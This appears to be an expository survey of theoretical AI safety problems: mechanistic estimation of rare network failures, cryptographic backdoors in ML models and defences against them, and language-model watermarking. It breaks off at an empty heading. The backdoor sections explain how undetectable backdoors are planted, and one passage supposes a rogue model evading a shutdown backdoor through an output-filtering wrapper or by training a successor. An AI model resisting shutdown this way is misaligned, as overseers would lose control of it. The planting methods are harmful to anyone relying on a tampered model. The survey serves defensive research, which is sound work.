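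Without the third condition, the principle would be trivial, since sampling meets the first two on average. Nobody can prove or refute the general principle until somebody defines "mechanistic". But for a particular kind of network, a theorist can present an algorithm that plainly doesn't sample, and anyone can compare its error with that of sampling. ARC says it made the change because this finally gave it a concrete standard that was also tied to something useful, the probability of a catastrophe.

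ARC asks only that G match sampling because on some networks no estimator can do much better. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends only on the first ten, with no discernible pattern. Given an explanation that identifies those ten bits, G can try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that is never worse than sampling will be far better on trained networks, which have more structure.

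The first successes were on random problems. One was to estimate the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of each of k random planes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s algorithm adds one plane at a time and keeps the best low-degree polynomial approximation to the result. The same approach estimates the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. ARC has since published these methods as a general treatment of random products.

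### 2026: random networks

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues, funded by the Alignment Project, published the strongest result so far. It concerns *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The weights are random, but the estimator is given them and has to produce the right answer for that particular network.

The new estimator tracks cumulants up to some order K. For a network with a fixed number of layers of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The estimator takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem requires ε² to be at most about 1/n² and covers only polynomial activation functions, whereas the experiments used ReLU.

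| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

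The basic method dates from 2022, but the original version would have failed. A neuron's covariance with itself is much larger than its covariance with other neurons, so an approximation that works for pairs of different neurons is too crude for a single neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore handle terms with repeated neurons separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. ARC says it found the corrections only because it was trying to beat sampling, which is good evidence that adopting that goal was progress.

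The advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds 3 in a network with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities around one in 570,000, the relative error was under 30%. Sampling would need more than six million inputs to match that accuracy, which is about 1,100 times the computation.

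The estimates were also used to train a network of width 8, which learned to imitate a random network of width 16, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. But the estimator is reliable only for random weights, and training makes them less random.

### The contest and the problem of depth

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K for L hidden layers. At K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply this bound by 512. The first phase of ARC's public contest used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and contestants could use any method, including sampling.

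AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best entries tended to be variants of sampling. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers set the networks' width to 1,024 and depth to 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, is now 1/64, the same as for the paper's networks with four hidden layers.

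*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by a contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), reports that many strong entries ran the network on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. These entries still assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, so they aren't mechanistic in ARC's sense. One team reduced the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of the spaced inputs. The same team then reduced its final error by about 18% by running the network on spaced inputs, using cumulants to estimate the error in the averages at layer 9 of 32, and adjusting its final answer accordingly. A hybrid of sampling and cumulant propagation may be the best near-term prospect for deep networks.

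The results don't refute the matching sampling principle, because a better mechanistic method may exist. But ARC had said it strongly expected the best algorithm to avoid sampling, and the first phase did not support that expectation. Changing the dimensions makes the second phase a weaker test of the expectation.

### The current target

ARC's 2026 overview sets out a plan in four steps:

1. Watch training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
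2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour on the relevant inputs.
4. Train the model to reduce the estimate.

Only the third step has strong results, and only for random networks. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter more than all the low-order ones, so the estimator needs advice about which to track. The best idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to describe a structured distribution from which the weights could plausibly have been drawn at random. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It has also published *AlgZoo*, a set of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as hard test cases.

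Another gap is that nobody has a formula for real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC would allow sampling to learn about the inputs, but not about the model. It argues that training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, while nothing has shaped the world to do so. ARC has spent little time on this part. It has also deprioritized *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would flag a good-looking output produced for the wrong reasons.

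In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The riskiest assumption, which the director thinks is probably false, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. If the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

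### Can a digest replace the training run?

ARC wants to watch training because cryptography suggests that the finished weights may hide how a model works. But a full record of training is far longer than the model. Neyman's digest question is whether an efficiently computable summary about as long as the model would make the same properties easy to compute.

In a small version of Aaronson's candidate counterexample, N = 55 (5 × 11) and the training record is x = 1,000,003. The "model" is 8, the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 55. The properties of interest are the remainders for powers of other bases, such as 3ˣ.

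For bases that share no factor with 55, these remainders repeat every (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40 steps. Dividing x by 40 leaves a remainder of 3, so the digest is 3. It gives 2³ = 8 for the model and 3³ = 27 for the new property. Computing this digest requires the number 40, and anyone who knows that number can work out the factors of 55. For a large N, finding the corresponding number is therefore as hard as factoring N.

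Aaronson's example asks for a base whose powers modulo N run through every number below N that shares no factor with N. No such base exists when N is the product of two different odd primes, but a base with the longest possible cycle, such as 2 for N = 55, works instead.

The other repair is to generate a new N during training, in a way that never reveals its factors, and include N in the model. If N were fixed in advance, somebody could build the secret number into the digest algorithm, and the obstacle would disappear. A theorist would still have to show that no other short digest works, presumably under a hardness assumption stronger than the difficulty of factoring.

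A positive answer to Neyman's question would help ARC more than a negative one would hurt it. Even a proven counterexample might not damage ARC's plan, because the version of the matching sampling principle that covers training needs only good estimates of averages, while Neyman's question covers any property that is easy to compute from the full record.

### Where the estimation problems stand

- **A general heuristic estimator:** *Reframed.* The matching sampling principle replaced it and gave ARC a way to measure progress.
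- **The two matrix completion questions:** *Open.* The bounty has ended, but an algorithm or a hardness proof would still answer them.
- **Estimating rare probabilities:** *Advanced.* The method for wide random networks beats sampling by a large factor, but a rare failure that training has built into a network remains out of reach.
- **Matching sampling:** *Advanced.* Even for random networks, nobody has proved that a mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows, or at a fixed width as the permitted error shrinks. Both are well-defined problems for a theorist who doesn't want to wait for a definition of "mechanistic".
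- **The digest question:** *Open.* The repaired RSA example is a natural starting point for a conditional refutation.

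## Detecting and defending against backdoors

ARC's estimators look for failures that training may have caused by accident. A backdoor can be harder to find, because whoever planted it may have designed it to escape a search. UK AISI's backdoor problems run together three tasks that have different answers. Suppose a bank buys a loan model from a company it does not fully trust:

- **Detection in the model:** The bank examines the model and tries to tell whether it has a backdoor.
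- **Recognising a trigger:** The bank receives one application and tries to tell whether it is a trigger.
- **Removal:** The bank makes the model safe to use without finding out whether it had a backdoor.

Cryptographers have good evidence that detecting a backdoor by inspecting the model can be infeasible, but this leaves the other two tasks open. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies the distinction to models that only pretend to be aligned. Even if nobody can tell such a model from an honest one by inspecting it, an overseer may not need to, because they can examine each input as it arrives.

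### What the 2022 theorems prove

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) compares an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the dishonestly trained classifier's decision on any input by changing the input slightly, for example by altering the last digits of the amount requested in a loan application. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one.

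If the bank can only run the model (*black-box access*), the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The company adds a checker for *digital signatures*, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public one. The checker treats part of the input as a signed message and flips the model's decision if the signature is valid. Nobody without the secret key can forge a signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing many triggers does not help anyone else make a new one.

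A bank that can read the weights (*white-box access*) might find the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give two other constructions, both for networks with one hidden layer. In one, each hidden unit computes the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. The company draws the random weights so that adding a secret pattern to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. For example, a unit at 36 degrees goes from 0.81 to about −0.81. Every unit changes sign, which reverses the network's decision.

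The bank would have to solve *continuous learning with errors* to tell these weights from ordinary random ones, and that problem is as hard as the worst case of certain lattice problems. The other construction uses ReLU units and relies on the hardness of *sparse PCA*, the problem of finding a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which random-looking data vary more than expected.

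In both cases the company tampers only with the random numbers, so it could prove to the bank that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant the backdoor. The bank could prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself. However, such proofs take far more computation than the training, and they are little help to a bank that is paying the company to decide how to train the model.

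Outsiders can replicate the white-box backdoors, unlike the signature version. The company activates them by adding the same pattern to every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

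### The criticism of the cosine backdoor

Small changes that flip a classifier's decision often exist without any backdoor. If a classifier takes a million random bits and is wrong on 1% of inputs, then about 99% of all inputs are within 3,000 bit flips of one that it gets wrong. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Vaikuntanathan, gives the geometric argument for this. But the argument does not show which bits to flip. A backdoor key is therefore valuable only if its holder can do something that other people cannot do efficiently.

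Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper did not analyse this. They define the *strength* of a backdoor by comparing what the key holder and an efficient outsider can each do. A strength above 1 means the key gives an advantage. The cosine construction has a strength below 1, so an outsider without the key can do better than the key holder. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

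This is very probably one of the "technical issues" that Aaronson attributed to Gunn, Christ and Vafa, though the three do not appear to have published a separate paper about it. It does not refute the theorem that the cosine backdoor is undetectable, but it undermines the 2022 paper's claim that backdoored inputs, unlike naturally occurring adversarial ones, require a secret key. A bank with such a model still cannot tell whether the company has a key, but its more basic problem is that other people can manipulate the model too. The criticism does not affect the signature construction.

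Vaikuntanathan's lecture in April 2026 used the cosine construction for a different purpose. In Choi and Wu's notes, the secret pattern moves each cosine by a whole number of cycles, so two very different inputs get the same output. The notes do not connect this version with the criticism.

Collins, Cumberland and Dunn built the cosine backdoor with two standard Python libraries to find out whether an attacker would need specialised cryptographic software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, September 2026). They also ran statistical tests on its weights and outputs. A working implementation is evidence about how practical the attack is, but it cannot resolve the objection about strength.

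### Backdoors in less specialised networks

UK AISI asks for an undetectable backdoor that imposes less structure on the network than the cosine version does. One approach uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This guarantee doesn't cover a backdoored model and a clean one, because they compute different functions, and Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it is not strong enough by itself.

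Later work used obfuscation to plant white-box backdoors in some neural networks and language models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that these constructions are far too inefficient for practical use and require even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. A bank that found such a circuit in a loan model would have good reason to question it.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, needs no cosines and works at any depth. The first layer multiplies an input of n whole numbers by a random matrix to produce m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this layer. The attacker picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of the matrix at random from those whose product with the pattern is almost zero. Adding the pattern to any input then hardly changes the first layer's output. The construction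 requires that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much, so the final output hardly changes either.

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the strength is about 10^27, ignoring constants, logarithms and any stretching by the later layers. This strength depends on lattice problems being hard. The backdoor would be undetectable even if they were easy, because the honest and backdoored weights have nearly the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would not help a tester much.

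Without a backdoor, the squares of the million weights in a first layer of this size add up to about a million, give or take 1,400. The backdoor lowers the expected total by about 100. A bank that used this total to guess whether a model had a backdoor would be right about 51% of the time. No test can improve on that advantage over chance by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Cryptographers usually require the advantage to be much smaller, but one this size would be of little use to a bank with one model to check.

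The key gives its holder a different power from the one in the 2022 paper. The holder can take an application that the model approves and use the pattern to change every entry by one step, knowing that the output will stay almost the same. Adding the pattern to an application that the model refuses produces another that it refuses. Bogdanov and colleagues showed this effect on a trained network with pictures of ankle boots. The network placed a boot and its altered version much closer together than it placed two ordinary boots.

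Two other papers study classifiers closer to those used in practice, but their guarantees are weaker. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) uses sparse PCA to hide backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports experiments in which a backdoor survived several defences applied after training.

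| Construction | Tester's access | Models covered | Hardness assumption | What the key holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker, 2022 | Can only run the model | Any classifier | One-way functions | Flip any decision |
| Cosine, 2022 | All the weights | One hidden layer of cosines | Lattice problems | Flip any decision, though outsiders can do better |
| ReLU, 2022 | All the weights | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA | Raise the output on a chosen input |
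| Obfuscation | All the weights | Networks that contain obfuscated circuits | Indistinguishability obfuscation | Change the output on a chosen input |
| Random first layer, 2026 | All the weights and unlimited computing power | Any depth, with a frozen first layer | Lattice problems, for strength only | Find a second input with almost the same output |

### Attackers who can only poison the data

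In all these constructions, the attacker controls the random numbers or the weights, but many attackers control only some of the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot get cryptographic protection if the secret trigger rule enters training only through the examples' labels.

If training on labelled examples produces a model that recognises triggers, then the training procedure can learn the rule that identifies them. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. This proves that the attacker cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard for such a defender to learn.

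Suppose triggers make up 10% of the inputs, and the attacker's model misses 5% of them and reacts to 1% of the other inputs. The defender's copy would have an expected error of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.4%. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't change this, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and if it is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same form. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when the key was drawn so that recovering it would solve a standard cryptographic problem.

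The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers. This is a large assumption, because a defender who has the weights may still not know which inputs are triggers. A bank might collect some after an attack or by having a team try to break the model, but this is difficult if the attacker keeps triggers rare. The theorem also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves. It concerns only reconstructing the rule and does not show how to detect or remove a backdoor.

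### A game about recognising triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker alter the model in any way, but ask less of the defender, who only has to judge one input at a time. They define a defendable class of functions by a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
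2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender, who can read the function's full description and draw random examples of its outputs, says whether the input is a trigger.

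The random draw in step 2 is essential. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest. If the attacker knew x* in advance, it could choose an f that outputs 1 only at x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only at another random input. The defender would see a function that outputs 0 on the given input either way, and could do no better than guess. However, real attackers often choose their own triggers, and the theorems do not cover an attacker who chooses f and the trigger together.

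How well a defender with unlimited computing power can protect a class of functions against backdoors depends almost entirely on the class's *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, the class of alarms that each sound above some set temperature has VC dimension 1. At any one temperature, some of these alarms would sound and others would stay silent, but none would sound at 20 degrees and stay silent at 30.

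By Theorem 4.1, the best success rate a defender can guarantee is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)), where Θ hides a constant factor. This rate therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC. The defender draws a batch of random examples, uses them to predict the output at the suspicious input, and repeats this with many batches. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual output, the defender calls the input a trigger.

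For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of one in 100,000, at most 20% of batches of 20,000 examples contain an input on which f and f* differ. Predictions from the other batches are wrong on at most one input in 2,000 on average. A majority vote over a few thousand batches is then right at least 99.8% of the time. The same argument, with the batch size adjusted for each case, gives the lower limits in the table.

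| Fraction of inputs the attacker may change | Defender's best guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50%, the same as guessing |
| 1 in 1,000 | Between about 85% and 99.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | At least 99.8% |

The first row shows why a threshold exists. The attacker can use a distribution over ten equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and flip the label of whichever input is drawn as the trigger. If f is a uniformly random labelling of those inputs, so is f*, and the defender cannot tell them apart.

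For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the theorem is useful only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. A backdoor triggered by a random ten-character password easily meets that condition. But the defender would need an enormous number of examples, and the prediction method may take far too long to run, so theorists also need to know what an efficient defender can do.

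### The gap between learning and obfuscation

Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The defender can learn the function from examples, then compare the learned function's output on the suspicious input with the original function's output.

At the other extreme, they show that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, under cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can start with a pseudorandom function, change its output at the trigger and obfuscate the program. The function's outputs already look random, so one changed output does not stand out, and obfuscation keeps the defender from finding the change in the code.

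Between these extremes, decision trees show how a defender can succeed without learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and every tree in the class has at most 100 leaves. A random input then reaches a leaf more than 14 questions deep at most 0.3% of the time, so the defender can call any input that reaches such a leaf a trigger.

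To see why this catches backdoors, suppose that x* reaches a leaf at most 14 questions deep in both the original tree and the altered one. The two leaves fix at most 28 bits, so at least one input in 2^28 (about 268 million) reaches both, and the trees disagree on all of those inputs. An attacker who may change only a smaller fraction of inputs therefore has to put x* more than 14 questions deep in the altered tree, unless it was already that deep in the original, which happens in 0.3% of cases. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size trees have a defence that takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

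This is not quite what UK AISI wants, because an efficiently defendable class needs a defence that works for every distribution. An attacker who could choose the distribution might concentrate the inputs in deep leaves, and the defender could then learn nothing from depth.

Christiano and colleagues already prove that efficient defendability does not imply efficient PAC learnability, so the bare separation is not open. What remains is to separate the two further, which is the subject of their Conjecture 5.4. UK AISI's version of the problem asks for a *natural* class that separates them. A convincing answer would need three parts:

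- a polynomial-time defender that works for every distribution of inputs;
- a proof, presumably under a hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can PAC learn the class;
- a reason to call the class natural, such as that theorists already studied it for other purposes.

The first two parts are in tension because the usual way to show that a class is hard to learn is to fit a pseudorandom function into it, and the attack on circuits also uses one. The best hope is that the defender can read the function's description, while a PAC learner sees only examples. A theorist should therefore look for functions simple enough that reading the description reveals their pattern, but complicated enough that examples alone do not. UK AISI's small-circuits model might be a place to look, since most encryption needs large circuits.

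The problem still appears to be open as of October 2026. For anyone who wants to work on it, good starting points are the paper's own wording of the conjecture and the later papers that cite it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The signature backdoor shows that a backdoor can be easy to remove even when it is hard to detect. If the signature has to be in the last few hundred coordinates of the input, the bank can overwrite those coordinates with random values every time it uses the model, which, as Choi and Wu note, destroys any signature. The bank never learns whether there was a backdoor, but it has to know where a signature would go.

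*Randomised smoothing* needs less knowledge of the attack. The bank adds random noise to many copies of an application and takes a majority vote of the model's decisions. If the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the model makes the same decision on 99% of noisy copies, no change to the input smaller than about 1.16 can alter the result of the vote. But an attacker who knows how much noise the bank uses can plan a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless on honest applications. The vote can also be consistently wrong, because the attacker could have corrupted the model's decisions on a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

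A stronger approach comes from Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, in the work that UK AISI cites as Goldwasser et al. (2025). Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, explains what they require of a repair method, given any model that is accurate on average:

- **Safety:** On every input, the repaired answer has almost the same distribution as one that somebody could have produced from clean data alone, without the suspicious model.
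- **Accuracy:** The repaired model is accurate on average.
- **Efficiency:** The repair costs much less than learning from clean data again.

The safety condition makes detection unnecessary, because if someone without the model could have produced the same answers, nothing the attacker hid in the model can have influenced those answers.

The repair relies on *random self-reducibility*, which means that a function's value at one input can be computed from its values at random inputs. Suppose the true function is a straight line, and the bank wants its value at 10 but suspects that 10 is a trigger. The bank picks a random step, say 7, and queries the model at 17 and 24. If the values there are 56 and 77, the value at 10 must be 2 × 56 − 77 = 35. The bank never queries the model at 10, so the model's output there doesn't affect the result.

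In Vafa's main example, the true function is a polynomial of degree d over a finite field, and the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d+1)) of inputs. The bank draws a random line through the input it cares about and queries the model at d + 1 other points on the line. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so the attacker cannot steer the bank toward corrupted ones. For degree 3, the model may be wrong on one input in 12, and the bank makes four queries. With probability at least 2/3, all four answers are right and the bank can calculate the true value from them. If it repeats this 250 times and takes the most common result, the chance of error is about one in a million.

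This method works only if the correct answers have a known structure. Christiano and colleagues report that a defender who repairs one answer at a time can handle functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. To produce a whole clean model, the defender needs the function to be *Fourier-heavy*, meaning that some simple wave-like patterns account for much of its behaviour. Nobody knows a comparable structure for the correct answers to chatbot questions, so extending the method to language models would need a new idea about what can be learned from random questions.

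UK AISI also asks whether further training removes backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that it doesn't always. Their method converts any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. It makes the output immune to a change in any single weight. For example, three copies of a classifier could take a majority vote, so that changing one weight would affect at most one vote and leave the result the same. Gradient descent measures how the output responds to each weight separately, so here it would find no response.

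A bank that could see the weights would notice that training had no effect, and could instead change many weights at once. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can also survive training. An answer would matter more to a careful buyer.

For classifiers, removing a backdoor and recognising its triggers are closely linked, because a defender who can work out the right label for an input can compare it with the model's label to see whether the model was wrong. This comparison fails for systems that write text, because a repaired answer may differ from the model's even when both are acceptable. A defender might then be able to repair answers without being able to recognise triggers. Greg Gluch and Goldwasser study this relationship between mitigation and detection in a 2025 paper that UK AISI recommends.

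### Backdoors as safeguards

UK AISI also asks whether backdoors could serve as a security measure, for example by preventing a model from considering certain harmful plans. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a more modest use, proving who trained a model. The trainer reveals the secret pattern, and anyone can check it by running the model on an input of all zeros and then on the pattern. If the outputs are almost the same, the claim is genuine, because nobody else could have found such a pattern efficiently. Once revealed, the pattern can't serve as proof again, but the trainer could instead repeatedly give zero-knowledge proofs of having one.

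Shutting down a rogue model is much harder, because the model may try to remove the safeguard. Aaronson describes two ways it could do so without finding the secret command. It could run inside a wrapper program that detects and replaces output resembling a shutdown, or it could train a second AI with the same goals and no shutdown command. He asks how to define an unremovable backdoor, or at least one that a model can remove only by giving up more of its capabilities than it is willing to lose.

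His examples suggest two requirements for such a definition. Because the wrapper reacts to the shutdown rather than the command, the backdoor's effect has to be as hard to recognise as its trigger. And because nothing in the first model's weights can prevent the training of a second model, the definition has to compare the resources needed to remove the backdoor with those needed to train a new model. A backdoor might then count as unremovable if every efficient way of disabling it either takes about as many resources as retraining or reduces the model's performance by some stated amount.

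The repair methods of Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan limit what this definition could achieve. If a bank can remove any backdoor from a certain kind of model with little computation, a rogue model of that kind can remove its own. Better defences against malicious backdoors will therefore also narrow the range of models in which a backdoor could work as a safeguard.

### Where the backdoor problems stand

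The table gives the seven different backdoor problems from UK AISI's two pages, followed by Aaronson's question.

| Problem | Number on the complexity page | Number on the cryptography page | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone improve the formal notions of defendability? | 1 | 1 | Open | Backdoor strength is a better way to measure attacks, but nobody appears to have improved the definition of defence. |
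| When is defence possible? | 2 | 2 | Advanced | Kaneko's theorem covers attackers who act only through labels, if the defender has labelled triggers. |
| What other methods could work? | 3 | 4 | Open | The known repair methods predate the list and need a truth with known structure. |
| Is there a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable? | 4 | 5 | Open | The defence for decision trees requires uniformly random inputs. |
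| Can backdoors be a security measure? | 5 | – | Advanced | A backdoor can prove who trained a model, but nobody has shown that one can reliably restrain a model. |
| Does further training remove backdoors? | – | 3 | Open | Some backdoors survive gradient descent, but the question remains for white-box undetectable ones. |
| Is there an undetectable backdoor that needs less structure? | – | 6 | Advanced | The 2026 construction works at any depth, but it needs a frozen random first layer and does not flip decisions. |
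| What is an unremovable backdoor? | – | – | Open | Aaronson posed the question without proposing a formal definition. |

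## Watermarking the output of language models

The key to a watermark lets its holder recognise what a model has written but, unlike the key to a backdoor, gives no hidden control over the model. Google and Anthropic now use watermarks derived from the one Aaronson designed at OpenAI. Other theorists have since proved stronger guarantees and a limit on what any watermark can do.

### What a watermark has to achieve

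A watermarking scheme changes how a model picks its words and comes with a detector that uses a secret key. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that the detector gets only the text, not the prompt or the model, because nothing else is available in practice. Theorists want a scheme to meet four conditions:

- **Detection:** The key holder recognises marked text and hardly ever flags unmarked text.
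- **Quality:** The text is as good as it would have been without the mark.
- **Undetectability:** Nobody without the key can tell that there is a mark.
- **Robustness:** Nobody can cheaply remove the mark while keeping the text's quality.

Watermarking is possible only when the model has a choice of words. *Entropy* measures that choice in bits. A choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four has two. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that after "The ball rolls down the", a model gives the word "hill" a probability of more than 99%. A list of the first 200 prime numbers has almost no entropy, so there is nowhere to put a watermark.

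It is less clear how much room computer code leaves for a watermark. Aaronson's blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (August 2026) argues that most code has plenty of entropy, since a programmer can choose variable names and write a+b or b+a. One reader replied that automatic formatters remove many of these choices and that models copy the conventions of the code they are editing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other writing.

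There are two alternatives to a watermark. A company could store everything its model writes and look texts up later, but people would edit the text first, so the company would have to search for partial matches, which could reveal what other customers had been asking. The company could instead train a classifier to recognise AI writing. In 2023, Aaronson expected classifiers to get worse as models came closer to human writing, and noted that existing ones had classified parts of the Bible as machine-written. By 2026, he was sending colleagues to a commercial classifier, Pangram, as a first line of defence. A reader suggested that such tools work because training now gives models strong stylistic patterns. If so, their accuracy depends on patterns that developers may change, whereas theorists can calculate the error rate of a watermark.

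### The Gumbel scheme

Aaronson outlined his method, now known as the Gumbel scheme, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the company's server picks one at random. His method leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces the random pick with a pseudorandom one.

For each candidate token i, a pseudorandom function takes the last few tokens and the candidate and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. The server picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the probability the model gives token i. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model considers three words.

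| Candidate | Probability p | Pseudorandom number r | Power 1/p | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.49 |
| wet | 0.25 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.66 |
| windy | 0.25 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.13 |

The server picks "wet". An unlikely word faces a higher power, so it needs an r very close to 1 to win.

This rule gives each token exactly the probability the model assigned to it. To see why, imagine that each candidate has an alarm clock that rings at time −ln(r_i)/p_i. The candidate with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is the one whose clock rings first. If r_i is uniformly random, the clock rings at random with an average rate of p_i. The three rates add up to 1, so the clock for "grey" rings first half of the time and the other two each ring first a quarter of the time. Each choice therefore looks like an ordinary sample to anyone without the key.

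The detector recomputes r for every token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). In the example, "wet" adds ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. The detector doesn't need the model's probabilities, which it couldn't compute without the prompt. According to slides from UC San Diego, only about half the groups in a class implemented the scheme and its score correctly, and a common mistake was to use the probabilities in the score.

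In unmarked text, the r of each token is a random number, and the token's score averages 1. In marked text, the winning token tends to have a high r. If its probability was 1/k, its r behaves like the largest of k random numbers, and its score averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. That is 1.5 for "grey" and about 2.08 for each of the other two, which gives an average of 1.79 per token. The table compares the total scores of marked and unmarked text, assuming that every token offers the same three-way choice and no sequence of tokens repeats. The ranges are one standard deviation either side of the average.

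| Tokens | Unmarked text | Marked text | Gap, in standard deviations of unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 ± 3 | 18 ± 4 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 25 ± 5 | 45 ± 6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 100 ± 10 | 179 ± 12 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 400 ± 20 | 717 ± 24 | 15.8 |

With 100 tokens and a threshold of 150, the detector would flag about six in a million unmarked texts and miss less than 1% of marked ones.

Real text has less entropy than this. If every token were a choice between a word with 99% probability and one with 1%, the average score in marked text would be only 1.048, and a gap of four standard deviations would take about 6,900 tokens instead of about 26. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to log(1/α)/δ², where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the length, while cutting the error rate from one in a thousand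 to one in a million only doubles it. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype that needed a few hundred tokens.

The mark survives light editing because the score is a sum over short sequences. With the five-token sequences Aaronson used, replacing every tenth token changes half of the sequences, but a 100-token text from the example would still score about 140 on average. Shorter sequences would survive more editing but would make the pattern easier to notice, because each sequence would recur more often.

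### Does the mark lower quality?

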